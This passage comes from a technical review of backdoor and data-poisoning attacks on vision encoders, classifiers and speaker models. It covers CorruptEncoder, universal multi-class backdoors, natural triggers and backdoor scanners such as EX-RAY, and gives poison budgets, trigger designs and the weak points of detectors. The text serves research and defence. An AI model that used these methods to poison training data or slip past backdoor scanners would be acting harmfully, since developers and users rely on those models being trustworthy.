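To test this, the team made one view of each poisoned photo from the version with the trigger and the other from the clean original. Average false positives for the target class fell from 461 to 52, whereas the attack should have worked at least as well as before if the simple explanation were right.

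| Training data | Accuracy on triggered photos | False positives for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.95% | 22.8 |
| Trigger can appear in both views | 42.5% | 461.1 |
| Trigger in one view only | 47.2% | 52.0 |
| One view only, plus random photos with the trigger in both views | 47.5% | 46.8 |

The clean model had 22.8 false positives, so the change removed about 93% of those that the backdoor had added. The last row covers the possibility that the encoder hadn't learned to recognise the trigger. The team put the trigger in both views of some random photos from any class, and the attack still failed. That check is not conclusive, because the extra photos made up only 0.5% of the data and taught the encoder to associate the trigger with many different things.

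Saha and colleagues suggest that the trigger has to be in both views because it helps the encoder match them. A patch that always looks the same is much easier to recognise than a dog in different poses, so the encoder becomes very good at detecting it. As the patch only appears with Rottweilers, the encoder associates it with them.

The result is awkward for the blending model as well. With the trigger in only one view, the similarity between the views becomes

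$$(1-\alpha)\,f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha\,f(e)^\top f(x^+)$$

This still has a cross term. With α at 0.5, its weight is the same as when both views had the trigger, so the formula predicts an attack of about the same strength. But the formula doesn't account for changes in α during training. The encoder can learn to ignore the trigger, which brings α close to zero and makes the two views match perfectly. Contrastive training teaches encoders to ignore changes in colour in the same way. When both views have the trigger, the encoder gains nothing by ignoring it and can use it to tell the pair apart from other photos. The accuracy figures fit this reading, because the trigger did no more harm to the one-view model than to the clean one.

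### When one view is enough

The explanation that failed for Saha and colleagues seems to hold for CorruptEncoder, an attack introduced in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022). CorruptEncoder depends on the two views of a picture being different. Each poisoned picture shows an object from the target class and the trigger, placed apart on an unrelated background. Random crops will often include the object in one view and the trigger in the other, and training pulls the two together.

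On a task with 100 ImageNet classes and "hunting dog" as the target, CorruptEncoder succeeded 89.9% of the time, against 14.3% for the patch attack. When the team changed the cropping so that both views came from nearly the same part of a picture, CorruptEncoder's success rate fell to 0.9%, the same as for an unattacked encoder. So the pull between different views does seem to create the backdoor in this attack.

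The two results are compatible given what else is in the view with the trigger. In the test by Saha and colleagues, that view usually showed the Rottweiler too, so an encoder could ignore the trigger and still match two views of the same dog. In CorruptEncoder, that view shows only the trigger on an unrelated background. The encoder has nothing else there to match with the object, so it has to link the trigger itself to the target. Neither paper tests this explanation. Repeating the one-view experiment with the dog removed from the view that has the trigger would test it.

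Linking the trigger to an object helps the attacker only if the classifier classifies the object correctly. Zhang and colleagues point out that training pulls the trigger and the object towards each other, so the object's embedding can move away from the centre of its own class. If the object was already near the edge of that class, it may cross into another, and triggered pictures will then be classified there too. A second version, CorruptEncoder+, adds pictures that combine the reference image with others of the same class, which pulls the object's embedding back towards the centre. The success rate on the hunting-dog task rose from 89.9% to 97.8% with the same number of poisoned pictures.

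CorruptEncoder+ therefore corrects the same kind of error that made BadEncoder fail with the wrong truck photos. A trigger can be tied very firmly to a point that is slightly wrong. A loose cluster is a different problem, in which the triggered pictures are centred on the right point but scatter around it. Either problem can put a triggered picture on the wrong side of a class boundary.

### A worked example with three classes

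An invented example shows why a triggered input that misses the target class usually lands in a similar one. Suppose embeddings lie in a plane and only their direction matters. The target class points at 0 degrees, a similar class at 20 degrees and an unrelated class at 90 degrees. The classifier scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the class's direction and the picture's embedding, then picks the class with the highest score. CLIP scores its class sentences this way, and a trained linear classifier does something close to it.

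An attacker aims triggered pictures at 0 degrees, but one of them lands 12 degrees off, on the side of the similar class.

| Class | Angle from the picture | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 12 degrees | 0.978 |
| Similar | 8 degrees | 0.990 |
| Unrelated | 78 degrees | 0.208 |

The picture is classified as the similar class by a margin of 0.012. The attack has placed it very near the target and far from the unrelated class, but it still counts as a failure in the attack success rate.

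The boundary between the target and the similar class is halfway between them, at 10 degrees. To reach the unrelated class, a picture would have to pass 55 degrees. If the errors follow a normal distribution around the target with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, 10.6% of triggered pictures fall beyond 10 degrees and are labelled as the similar class. About three in a trillion fall beyond 55 degrees.

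If the user's label set doesn't include the similar class, the class nearest the target is the unrelated one, with a boundary at 45 degrees. The attack success rate then rises from 89.4% to almost 100%, although the encoder, trigger and embeddings are unchanged. If the label set includes the similar class but not the target, almost all of the triggered pictures are classified as the similar class.

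Changing the assumptions one at a time shows what matters most.

| Change to the example | Share labelled as the similar class |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6% |
| Tighter cluster (standard deviation of 4 degrees) | 0.6% |
| Looser cluster (standard deviation of 12 degrees) | 20.2% |
| Similar class at 10 degrees from the target | 26.6% |
| Similar class at 30 degrees from the target | 3.0% |
| Aim off by 4 degrees towards the similar class | 22.7% |

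An aiming error of only 4 degrees more than doubles the leakage, which is why the position of a reference image matters so much.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a target can have similar classes on many sides. Suppose there are ten, each 20 degrees from the target in its own direction, and that errors in those directions are independent. Together they receive about 67% of the triggered pictures, though each gets less than 7%, and the target gets the other 33%. This could help explain why the Rottweiler attack was so much weaker when the classes included about 120 dog breeds than when they included a dozen. It would also mean that a target could be the most frequently predicted class and still receive fewer than half of the pictures.

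Errors need not be random either, because in the blending model a triggered picture keeps some of its own content. If the trigger makes up 80% of the blend and points exactly at the target, content at 90 degrees moves the result to 14 degrees, where it goes to the similar class. Content on the opposite side would move the result 14 degrees the other way, and the picture would stay with the target. Leakage into a given class should therefore depend on what the picture originally showed.

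### Measurements, inferences and possible refutations

Jia and colleagues found that the embeddings of triggered pictures were much more similar to the reference image's embedding in their backdoored encoder than in a clean one. Saha and colleagues plotted 50 triggered photos among 500 clean ones. The triggered photos were close to the target class in the backdoored encoder but scattered almost evenly in a clean one. (The target in the plot is Rottweiler according to the text and tabby cat according to the caption.) They made the plot with t-SNE, which reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and distorts distances, so it couldn't show a miss of 12 degrees.

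The one direct observation of what happens when the target label is missing comes from Li and colleagues. They attacked an encoder with "truck" as the target, then trained a classifier on labels that didn't include it. Triggered pictures tended to go to classes such as bus, pickup truck and train. This is what we would expect from the example, but they give no counts and don't say how often a clean encoder produced the same labels. In these transfer tests they measured only the loss of accuracy. One classifier, for instance, fell from 55.7% on clean pictures to 20.5% on triggered ones, which doesn't show whether the wrong labels were similar to "truck".

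The link between the two kinds of evidence is an inference, because none of these papers measures the angles from individual triggered pictures to the target and to a similar class, then checks whether those angles predict the label. The 8-degree spread and the 20-degree gap are made up.

A task with many similar classes should produce more misses, but success rates on different datasets don't settle whether it does. CorruptEncoder had its lowest success rate, 72.1%, on a dataset where every class is a breed of cat or dog. But it reached 89% on a dataset of only flowers, and CTRL did better on the pets than on any of the other three tasks. The targets also differed between datasets, and Zhang and colleagues don't report where the misses went.

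The geometry may not apply to ordinary supervised models. In their later paper, Li and colleagues took clean pictures of the target class and counted how many of their nearest neighbours were poisoned. For a contrastive encoder trained with MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% were poisoned, roughly the same as the share that were clean pictures from the target class. In supervised models, the poisoned pictures were no closer to the target than pictures from other classes were. They formed a separate cluster, and the final layer had learned to give that cluster the target's label. A separate cluster gives no reason to expect that triggered inputs that narrowly miss the target would land in a similar class. If supervised backdoors leak just as much, something else must explain it, perhaps the final layer.

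Even in contrastive encoders, the leakage has more than one possible explanation. The trigger might move the embeddings of pictures to points scattered around the centre of the Rottweilers, as in the example. Or the encoder might have tied the trigger to features that many dogs share, such as ears and muzzles, so that the embeddings centre on a point somewhere among the breeds. One result from Li and colleagues fits the second explanation. When they built classifiers on earlier and earlier layers of a backdoored encoder, the attack success rate fell from 86.4% to 15.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 64.5%. This suggests that the link between trigger and target forms mainly in the later layers, where encoders tend to represent whole objects and their parts. The average embedding of the triggered pictures would help to distinguish the two explanations. It should be at the centre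 of the Rottweilers if scatter alone causes the leakage, but shifted towards dogs in general if shared features do.

If the whole account is right, triggered pictures labelled as Dobermans should lie near the boundary with Rottweilers, or at least among the dogs. Finding them far from both breeds would be hard to explain. The classes closest to the target in a clean encoder should also gain the most triggered pictures, after subtracting the clean model's own mistakes. The easiest test is again to change the label set, this time by deleting Doberman. The account would be wrong if the pictures previously labelled Doberman scattered among unrelated classes, such as teapots and ambulances, instead of moving to Rottweiler or another breed.

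## An attack on a thousand classes at once: similar classes with similar triggers

In the supervised models that Li and colleagues tested, poisoned pictures formed their own cluster, which gives no reason to expect them to land in classes similar to the target. But a supervised model could still confuse two targets because their triggers look alike. *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, by Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, describes an attack that deliberately gives similar classes similar triggers. The attacker poisons a classifier's training data so that they can push any picture into any class, using a different trigger for each class.

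Schneider and colleagues estimate that attacking every class separately with existing methods, which need hundreds of poisoned images per class, would require altering over 10% of the dataset. Their own attack on ImageNet-1k used two to eight images per class.

### What the codes do

Each trigger displays a 30-bit code that describes where its class lies in the feature space of another, publicly available model. Each bit shows which side of the average the class falls on along one direction in that space. Rottweilers and Dobermans lie close together, so most of their bits should agree. The code appears as a small grid of black and white squares in a corner of the picture in the patch version, and as a tint over the whole picture in the blended version.

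A shortened example with invented codes shows the effect.

| Class | Code |
|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Doberman | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Teapot | 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 |

A picture poisoned for Doberman also teaches the model seven of the eight bits in the Rottweiler trigger, so the Rottweiler attack needs fewer pictures of its own. But the two triggers differ only in the sixth bit, so a model that hasn't learned that bit can't tell them apart, although five other bits still separate both from the teapot trigger.

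### One poisoned image per class

The paper's name for the benefit is inter-class poison transferability. For two sets of classes A and B with no class in common, it means that

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathrm{ASR}_a \uparrow \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \mathrm{ASR}_b \uparrow$$

The upward arrows mark a rise in the average success rate. To test whether a rise in one group of classes leads to a rise in the other, the team put 100 ImageNet-1k classes in B and poisoned exactly one image for each. They then increased the number of poisoned images for the other 900 classes. The success rate on the classes in B rose from almost nothing to over 70%. With random patches, which carry no information about similarity, poisoning the other classes didn't raise the success rate on B.

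The attack doesn't need many other classes. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, success on the observed classes was 72.8% when the rest of the poison covered 900 classes and 67.7% when it covered only 100. The model seems to learn the individual bits, and almost any hundred classes would include plenty of examples of each bit as 0 and as 1. Schneider and colleagues don't break the results down by similarity, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a class gets more help from similar classes than from the rest.

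This experiment measures only transferability, such as whether poisoning Doberman makes the Rottweiler trigger better at producing "Rottweiler". Leakage is a different effect, though shared bits could cause both.

### The missing 4%

The main results on ImageNet-1k are success rates averaged over all 1,000 classes.

| Poisoned images | Feature-based patch | Random patch | Feature-based blend | Random blend |
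|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

The random patches either fail almost completely or work perfectly. The model learns them only late in training, once it starts to overfit. The feature-based patches work with far fewer images, but going from 5,000 to 8,000 images adds just 0.2 points. The random patches reached 100% with the same 8,000 images, so the model can evidently learn a thousand separate triggers.

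Schneider and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the codes, writing that 30 bits are too few to distinguish all the classes. Some classes may have identical codes, because similar classes share most of their bits by design. The number of bits alone would be a puzzling explanation, since 30 bits allow about 1.07 billion codes. If a thousand classes' codes were assigned at random, the chance of even one matching pair would be about 1 in 2,150.

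Two classes with the same code have the same trigger, and the model can give each picture only one answer, so their two success rates add up to at most 100%. The average success rate over all classes therefore can't exceed the number of different codes divided by the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a ceiling of 95.7% would mean 957 different codes, for example if 43 pairs of classes each shared a code. Random codes would produce that many pairs only if they were 13 or 14 bits long.

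The spread between classes fits this explanation. With 5,000 poisoned images, the median success rate was 100%, but at least one class had 0%, as would happen if two classes shared a code and the model always chose the same one. The appendix doesn't report which classes the failed images were assigned to, so it's an inference that the missing 4% landed on similar classes. Sorting the failures by how many bits separate the predicted class from the target would test this. Failures caused by the codes should fall mostly on classes zero, one or two bits away.

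Other experiments do include such a count. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), Fortier, Joshi and colleagues used short clicking sounds as triggers to attack a system that identifies 5,994 people by voice. They measured "trigger confusion", the share of triggered recordings that the model assigns to another trigger's target.

| Triggers for 20 targets | Average success rate | Trigger confusion |
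|---|---|---|
| A different click for each | 75.40% | 0.17% |
| The same click for all | 5.08% | 94.71% |

When all 20 target speakers shared one click as their trigger, each got about a twentieth of the recordings on average, but the shares ranged from 0.89% to 14.87%. Two classes with the same code might divide their pictures just as unevenly. The 20 speakers weren't chosen for having similar voices, so this confusion isn't leakage in itself. It would be leakage if the classes that shared a trigger were also similar, as they would be in the universal attack.

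Triggers can also be similar without being identical. In *NoiseAttack*, Miah, Icer and colleagues (2024) used random noise as the trigger, with weaker noise for one target and stronger noise for another. They calculated how often each noise level led to the other level's target. With 1% of the data poisoned, the results were as follows.

| Noise levels | Confusion, airplane pictures | Confusion, truck pictures |
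|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7.5 | 26.6% | 27.6% |
| 5 and 10 | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| 5 and 12.5 | 2.5% | 9.7% |

More poison usually reduced the confusion. The one odd exception was with 5% poison, airplane pictures and the two most different noise levels, where confusion was 21.4%. *SFIBA* (2025), on another attack meant to cover every class, similarly warns that backdoors for different classes weaken each other if their triggers aren't specific enough.

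So the features that let the universal attack work with few poisoned images probably also make it less precise. An attacker limited to 5,000 poisoned images would choose the feature-based patches, which succeed 95.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% for random ones. An attacker with 8,000 who needed to hit the exact class would do better with random patches, if the victim trained the model for long enough. Schneider and colleagues expect that longer codes would remove the ceiling but require more poisoned images.

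### From 2,000 to 6,000 classes

The team also tried the attack on larger sets of classes from the full ImageNet collection. They used 12,000 poisoned images for each set, so larger sets had fewer poisoned images per class.

| Classes | Poisoned images per class | Feature-based patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

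The first row is evidence against the claim that 30 bits are too few. A success rate of 99.73% on 2,000 classes requires at least 1,995 different codes, so 30 bits almost perfectly separated twice as many classes as ImageNet-1k has. But the team also took the codes from CLIP instead of a ResNet-18, attacked a larger network, and used the 2,000 classes with the most images, which may include fewer lookalikes than ImageNet-1k with its many dog breeds. Whichever of these made the difference, the ceiling on ImageNet-1k probably depends more on how well the codes separate its classes than on the number of bits.

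Schneider and colleagues attribute the collapse of the random patches to all-or-nothing learning. They emphasise that their own attack still works on the larger sets, but don't explain why it declines.

Shared codes are unlikely to explain all of the decline. The 91.75% on 4,000 classes requires at least 3,670 different codes. The 6,000-class set includes those 4,000 classes, and if their codes stayed about as distinct, the ceiling on the larger set would be at least 61%. The actual rate was 47.31%. (The team recalculated the codes for each set, so some that were distinct may have merged.)

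The more likely cause is the small amount of poison. On ImageNet-1k, going from five poisoned images per class to two lowered the success rate by about 15 points. Some of the failures on 6,000 classes could still be leakage, if the model had learned most of a code's bits and confused the target with a class whose code differed in the remaining bits. Or the trigger may have had little effect, and the model would then have still assigned many pictures to their true class.

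### Linking similar classes

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, wanted triggers that people can't see. They start with the same kind of code, 50 bits long in their main tests, and link any two classes whose codes differ in fewer than five bits. A graph neural network, a type of model in which linked items influence each other, then produces a faint pattern for each class. Similar classes get coordinated patterns, so that learning one helps the victim's model learn the others.

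With 0.16% of ImageNet-1k poisoned, or two images per class, this attack succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the earlier attack's blended triggers. With 0.62% poisoned, the success rates were almost equal, at 93.8% and 92.9%. Lin and colleagues suggest that links matter less once each class has enough poisoned images. They didn't compare their attack with the earlier patches, which are easy to see but reached 80.1% with two images per class.

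More relevant to leakage is a test in which they varied the number of links, with 0.62% of the data poisoned.

| Classes linked | Strongest trigger | Medium trigger | Faintest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 15.1% | 1.1% |
| Codes fewer than 5 bits apart | 93.1% | 91.3% | 82.0% |
| Codes fewer than 10 bits apart | 82.9% | 77.6% | 72.0% |

Some sharing between similar classes helps a lot, especially when the trigger is faint. Too much lowers the success rate again, which Lin and colleagues attribute to interference between the triggers. The ceiling in the earlier paper suggested the same trade-off, and here only the number of links changed. Again, the paper does not count which classes gained the lost pictures.

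They also varied the length of the codes, and success rose from 83.8% with 40 bits to 92.7% with 50 and 95.3% with 60. They explain that longer codes keep different classes from ending up in the same place, which supports Schneider and colleagues' explanation for their ceiling. But if the five-bit cutoff stayed the same, longer codes would also mean fewer links, which could have reduced interference by itself. The gain from 50 to 60 bits is also small, given that the paper reports figures from 91.3% to 93.8% for what seems to be the same 50-bit attack.

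### Why a similar class is hard to beat

The theory in *IU* suggests how leakage could arise in the final layer of a supervised model. That layer has a weight vector w for each class, much like the class directions in the earlier three-class example. If the trigger for target t shifts the features by v on average, the target's score gains on the score of another class k by

$$\Delta_{t,k} = (w_t - w_k)^\top v$$

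Similar classes are likely to have similar weight vectors, so the trigger raises the target's score only a little more than theirs. A trigger that lifts "Rottweiler" far above "teapot" may lift it only slightly above "Doberman". This is an inference from the formula, which Lin and colleagues use to explain why the attack succeeds. They don't discuss near misses.

Their summary measure could even hide the problem. The Trigger Separability Index divides the average of these gains over all other classes by their standard deviation, and a high value is supposed to mean a reliable attack. If a target gains 6 on each of 998 classes and loses 0.1 to one similar class, the index is about 31, roughly five times the values Lin and colleagues report for their best attacks. The index is this high even though the trigger favours the similar class over the target, because one class barely changes an average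 over a thousand.

In the *IU* results, 814 of the 1,000 classes had success rates of at least 90% and 45 had rates below 50%. The paper doesn't identify those 45. If they are classes that closely resemble others, such as dog breeds, that would support the idea that shared triggers make the attack less precise. But their triggers might also just have been hard for the model to learn.

The attack can also be weaker when a class has few similar classes. On CIFAR-10, the *IU* attack reached only 72.0% with 0.62% of the data poisoned. That is about 31 poisoned images per class, four times as many as on ImageNet-1k at the same rate. Lin and colleagues say that CIFAR-10's ten classes are too few for the triggers to reinforce each other.

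### Reaching a neighbour through the target

A second experiment by Fortier and colleagues comes closer to measuring the effect of similarity between classes. It involved speaker verification, in which a system accepts a recording as an enrolled person's voice if its embedding is close enough to that person's. The enrolled people weren't in the training data, so the team tied each trigger to a speaker who was, and tested whether the trigger could get a recording accepted as the voice of an enrolled person who sounded like that speaker.

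Success depended heavily on similarity. For 20 pairs with cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.73, the success rate was mostly below 20%. For the 20 most similar pairs, from 0.75 to 0.98, it exceeded 90% in several cases, although some attacks on these pairs still failed. Because each test is a yes-or-no decision about one person, the results don't show how often the neighbour would have scored higher than the trigger's actual target.

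Still, this system learned from labelled speakers, and its triggered recordings were near the target in the embedding space, unlike the poisoned pictures in Li and colleagues' supervised models. Developers often train speaker systems to place each person's recordings close together, which may explain the difference. If so, how a model learns its classes may matter as much as whether it learns from labels.

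## Similar classes confused without any attack

A small patch can push pictures into a similar class even when nobody has tampered with the model. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) downloaded an ordinary ImageNet classifier and found that a 25 by 25 pixel patch in the top-left corner made it classify 78% of hummingbird photos as juncos, another kind of small bird. When enlarged, the patch looks something like a junco's eyes and beak. The researchers call this patch a natural trigger, as opposed to an injected one, which an attacker has trained into the model.

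### Searching for the smallest pattern

Natural triggers turn up when defenders use trigger inversion to check a finished model for backdoors. The defender has the model and a few clean pictures, but doesn't know the trigger or the target. For each label y in turn, the method searches for a pattern t and a mask m, which sets where the pattern goes and how strongly it covers the picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, write the altered picture as

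$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot t$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search then adjusts m and t to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde{x}),\, y\big) + \sigma \lVert m \rVert$$

The first term is low when the model f assigns the altered pictures to y, and the second is low when the mask is small. According to *BEAGLE* (2023), Neural Cleanse starts with a small σ to find a pattern that works, then raises σ to shrink the pattern.

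Neural Cleanse treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor, but the pattern's size also depends on how close the classes are. In the earlier three-class example, the similar class is much nearer the target's boundary than the unrelated one, so its pictures need less change to cross it, which should generally mean a smaller pattern.

Liu and colleagues give the pattern sizes for every pair of classes in one clean CIFAR-10 model. They identify the classes only by number, so the names below follow the dataset's usual order.

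| Pictures of | Easiest class to reach | Pattern size |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Ship | 37 |
| Automobile | Truck | 47 |
| Bird | Deer | 35 |
| Cat | Dog | 24 |
| Deer | Dog | 31 |
| Dog | Cat | 33 |
| Frog | Bird | 32 |
| Horse | Deer | 38 |
| Ship | Airplane | 29 |
| Truck | Automobile | 57 |

In all ten rows, the easiest class to turn a vehicle into is another vehicle, and the easiest for an animal is another animal. If the easiest class were random, this would happen about once in 2,750 tries. Across all 90 pairs, the average pattern size is 49 within the two groups and 67 between them. Similarity doesn't explain everything, since an airplane needs a pattern of nearly the same size to become a ship (37) as to become a deer (38). These results come from only one model.

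### False alarms in the TrojAI competition

Natural triggers became a practical problem in TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Teams had to tell clean models from backdoored ones. In round 2, the models sorted artificial traffic signs into 5 to 25 classes. Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from injected ones.

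One clean model had two classes of blue octagon that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS, a backdoor scanner, found a patch resembling one of the symbols that was enough to make the model mistake one class for the other. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse wrongly reported a backdoor.

Scanners can't avoid this by looking only for tiny patterns, because the injected patches in round 2 covered from 85 to 3,200 pixels. ABS flagged 218 of the 552 clean models with a limit of 900 pixels, and more than 400 with a limit of 3,200. For round 3, IARPA used adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs, to move the classes further apart. The false-alarm rate fell, which supports the idea that close classes were part of the cause.

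### How EX-RAY tells the two apart

A scanner may find a trigger that makes a model classify pictures of class V as class T. EX-RAY checks whether that trigger relies on the ordinary differences between the two classes.

1. EX-RAY finds the smallest set of internal features that separates V from T. Copying those features from a T picture into a V picture must change the prediction to T, and copying them the other way must change it to V.
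2. It finds the smallest set that separates V pictures from the same pictures with the trigger on them, using the same two-way test.
3. It compares the two sets. If they largely overlap, the trigger is natural.
4. If they don't, it tries each set in the other's place. If the predictions still change as they should, the trigger also counts as natural.

A model passes as clean if all of its triggers are natural. In symbols, g computes the features at one layer, h turns them into a prediction, and M gives each feature a value from 0 (keep) to 1 (copy). The first step looks for the smallest M such that

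$$h\big(g(x_V)(1-M) + g(x_T)M\big) = T$$

$$h\big(g(x_T)(1-M) + g(x_V)M\big) = V$$

The second condition matters because a trigger can also work by hiding the features that make a picture look like V, without adding any features of T. When Liu and colleagues left that condition out, the method detected 157 of the backdoored models in round 2 instead of 198, with the same number of false alarms.

With M₁ and M₂ as the sets from the first two steps, the third step calls a trigger natural if

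$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > 0.8 \times \min\Big(\sum M_1,\, \sum M_2\Big)$$

In an invented example, M₁ is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0.5). A trigger whose M₂ is (0, 1, 0.8, 0, 0.5) overlaps with it completely, because the overlap and the smaller total are both 2.3. A trigger whose M₂ is (1, 0, 0.2, 1, 0) has an overlap of 0.2 out of 2.2, or 9%, so it looks injected.

The next table shows the effect of adding EX-RAY to ABS for models with patch triggers.

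| Models | False alarms, ABS alone | False alarms with EX-RAY | Backdoors caught, ABS alone | Backdoors caught with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| TrojAI round 4 | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
| ImageNet | 7 of 17 | 0 | 7 of 7 | 7 |

In round 2, EX-RAY removed 91% of the false alarms but missed 56 backdoored models that ABS had caught. With Neural Cleanse as the scanner, false alarms fell from 332 to 73 and correct detections from 180 to 127.

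Liu and colleagues examined one mistake of each kind. In a clean model, two signs were so alike that an arbitrary small pattern made the model classify one as the other. The pattern resembled neither sign, so EX-RAY classified it as an injected trigger. In a backdoored model, the two classes differed mainly in border color, red or white, and the attacker's trigger happened to be a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural.

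Natural triggers were also harder to remove than injected ones. After the model was retrained to ignore the cat-to-dog pattern, the smallest pattern for that pair grew from 24 to 59, still among the smallest in the model. In a backdoored model, the same retraining increased the size for the attacked pair from 21 to 106. This difference would fit with natural triggers coming from what the classes have in common, which retraining can't change much.

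### How widespread natural triggers are

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched 54 clean models from trusted sources (40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers) for patterns that worked like known backdoor attacks without being larger. They found 315 such "inherent backdoors", with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of the 50,000 validation photos to a single class. Some of the other results are less alarming. For example, one kind of trigger replaces half of the picture with another image.

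That patch worked on photos from nearly all of the 1,000 classes, so natural triggers aren't limited to similar pairs. Because Tao and colleagues chose target classes and pairs at random, their results can't show whether similar classes are easier to confuse, although the CIFAR-10 sizes suggest they are.

Natural triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. Among three models trained on different random 80% samples of CIFAR-10, a trigger found on one worked on the others 81% to 96% of the time. A natural trigger doesn't have to look like its target. For one pair of classes (dog to cat, if the classes are in the usual order), the trigger from one type of network showed features of the target class and also worked on a second type. The trigger from the second type was a random-looking pattern that rarely worked on the first.

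The two papers share several authors but disagree about natural triggers. *EX-RAY* treats them as an unavoidable result of similar classes and argues that scanners should ignore them. Tao and colleagues consider them as dangerous as injected backdoors, because an attacker can use them without touching the model. They object that existing scanners find too few, with Neural Cleanse finding 24 and ABS finding 53. Which view is right depends on whether the defender wants to know if someone has tampered with the model or if someone could fool it.

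The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) still lists "natural" Trojans among the complications for defenders. It describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

Encoders may be less affected. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) found that patterns recovered from clean encoders used far more pixels than those from backdoored ones and tended to cover the whole image. But its method searches for a pattern that gives all inputs similar embeddings, which is much harder than getting a hummingbird classified as a junco. A classifier built on a clean encoder could still have small natural triggers between similar classes.

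### Near misses that no attack caused

A model may classify a triggered goose image as a Doberman for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The trigger might contain dog-like features, or two classes might be so similar that almost any patch moves some images from one to the other. This is another reason to subtract a clean model's results from any count of leakage.

The size of this correction depends on the trigger. Trigger inversion searches a huge number of patterns for one that works, and a sticker chosen for other reasons would rarely work as well. The random-coloured patch in the Rottweiler experiment therefore probably didn't produce many false Dobermans by itself, although the clean counts needed to confirm this are missing. A trigger is more likely to cause such errors by itself when the attacker designs it to bring pictures close to the target, since it might then partly work on a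 clean model too.

### Naming the wrong target

A scanner that detects a backdoor usually also identifies its target class. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for language models, scores each class and reports the highest-scoring one as the target. If a backdoor targeting Rottweiler also made it easy to push inputs into Doberman, a scanner could correctly detect the backdoor but identify the wrong breed as its target.

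Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, explain how another class can outscore the target. In their simplified linear model, the score of a class is the length of its weight vector. The target's vector has one part from its own ordinary features, of length a, and another from the trigger, of length b. If the parts are at right angles, its score is

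$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$$

When a is 6 and b is 3, the target scores 6.7, but an unattacked class with unusually distinctive features might score 7. Their solution is to search only in directions at right angles to each class's own features. The target then scores 3, while the unattacked class scores 0.

Yang and colleagues mainly worry that no class will stand out and the scanner will miss the backdoor. They don't claim that the rival class tends to be similar to the target, so the Rottweiler example is an inference. Their correction assumes that the trigger adds nothing to other classes' scores. With leakage, that may not hold, and part of Doberman's score could remain after the correction.

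Liu and colleagues' figures for a backdoored CIFAR-10 model offer a partial check. The attack made the model classify automobiles as airplanes, which required a pattern of size 21. Ship to airplane, a pair the attack did not target, also required 21, and frog to bird required 23. A slightly less successful search could therefore have identified bird as the target. The difference is clearer when the sizes are averaged over all starting classes. Airplane has the smallest average, at 31, and bird has the next smallest, at 45.

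The same figures show no evidence that the backdoor made the target's closest class easier to reach. Ship was the closest class to airplane in the clean model, and its average was 74 in that model and 72 in the backdoored one. This compares only two models and measures the smallest pattern for each pair of classes, not where the attacker's own trigger sends pictures. But it fits the earlier finding that supervised models keep poisoned pictures in a separate cluster.

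Mistaking a similar class for the target seems more likely with a contrastive encoder, because the trigger ends up close to the target and therefore to its neighbouring classes. Wang and colleagues recovered triggers from encoders backdoored with BadEncoder, and these worked 97.0% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the original triggers. However, they guided each search with a reference picture of the true target. Repeating the search for the truck trigger with a picture of a car would show whether a neighbouring class gives an equally small trigger.

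Contrastive encoders could also make it harder to tell natural triggers from injected ones. EX-RAY assumes that an injected trigger has different features from the target class, and the method from Yang and colleagues assumes something similar. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to text by screening out words that already suggest a class, and warns that too strict a filter may remove the real trigger. Liu and colleagues tested an attack that makes the features of triggered pictures match those of the target. At the attack's strongest usable setting, EX-RAY still caught the backdoored model but also flagged 65% of the clean ones. The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which might reveal it. BadEncoder produces a similar match in the embeddings with much less loss of accuracy.

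## Text-to-image and vision-language models: damage to concepts near the target

A classifier can only confuse a fixed set of classes, but users can ask a text-to-image model for anything they can put into words, so an attack on one concept can spoil pictures of many others. The two main parts of these models are a text encoder, which turns the prompt into an embedding, and an image generator, which uses the embedding to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Tampering with either part can change the pictures ordinary users get.

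### Nightshade: attacking "dog" and damaging "husky"

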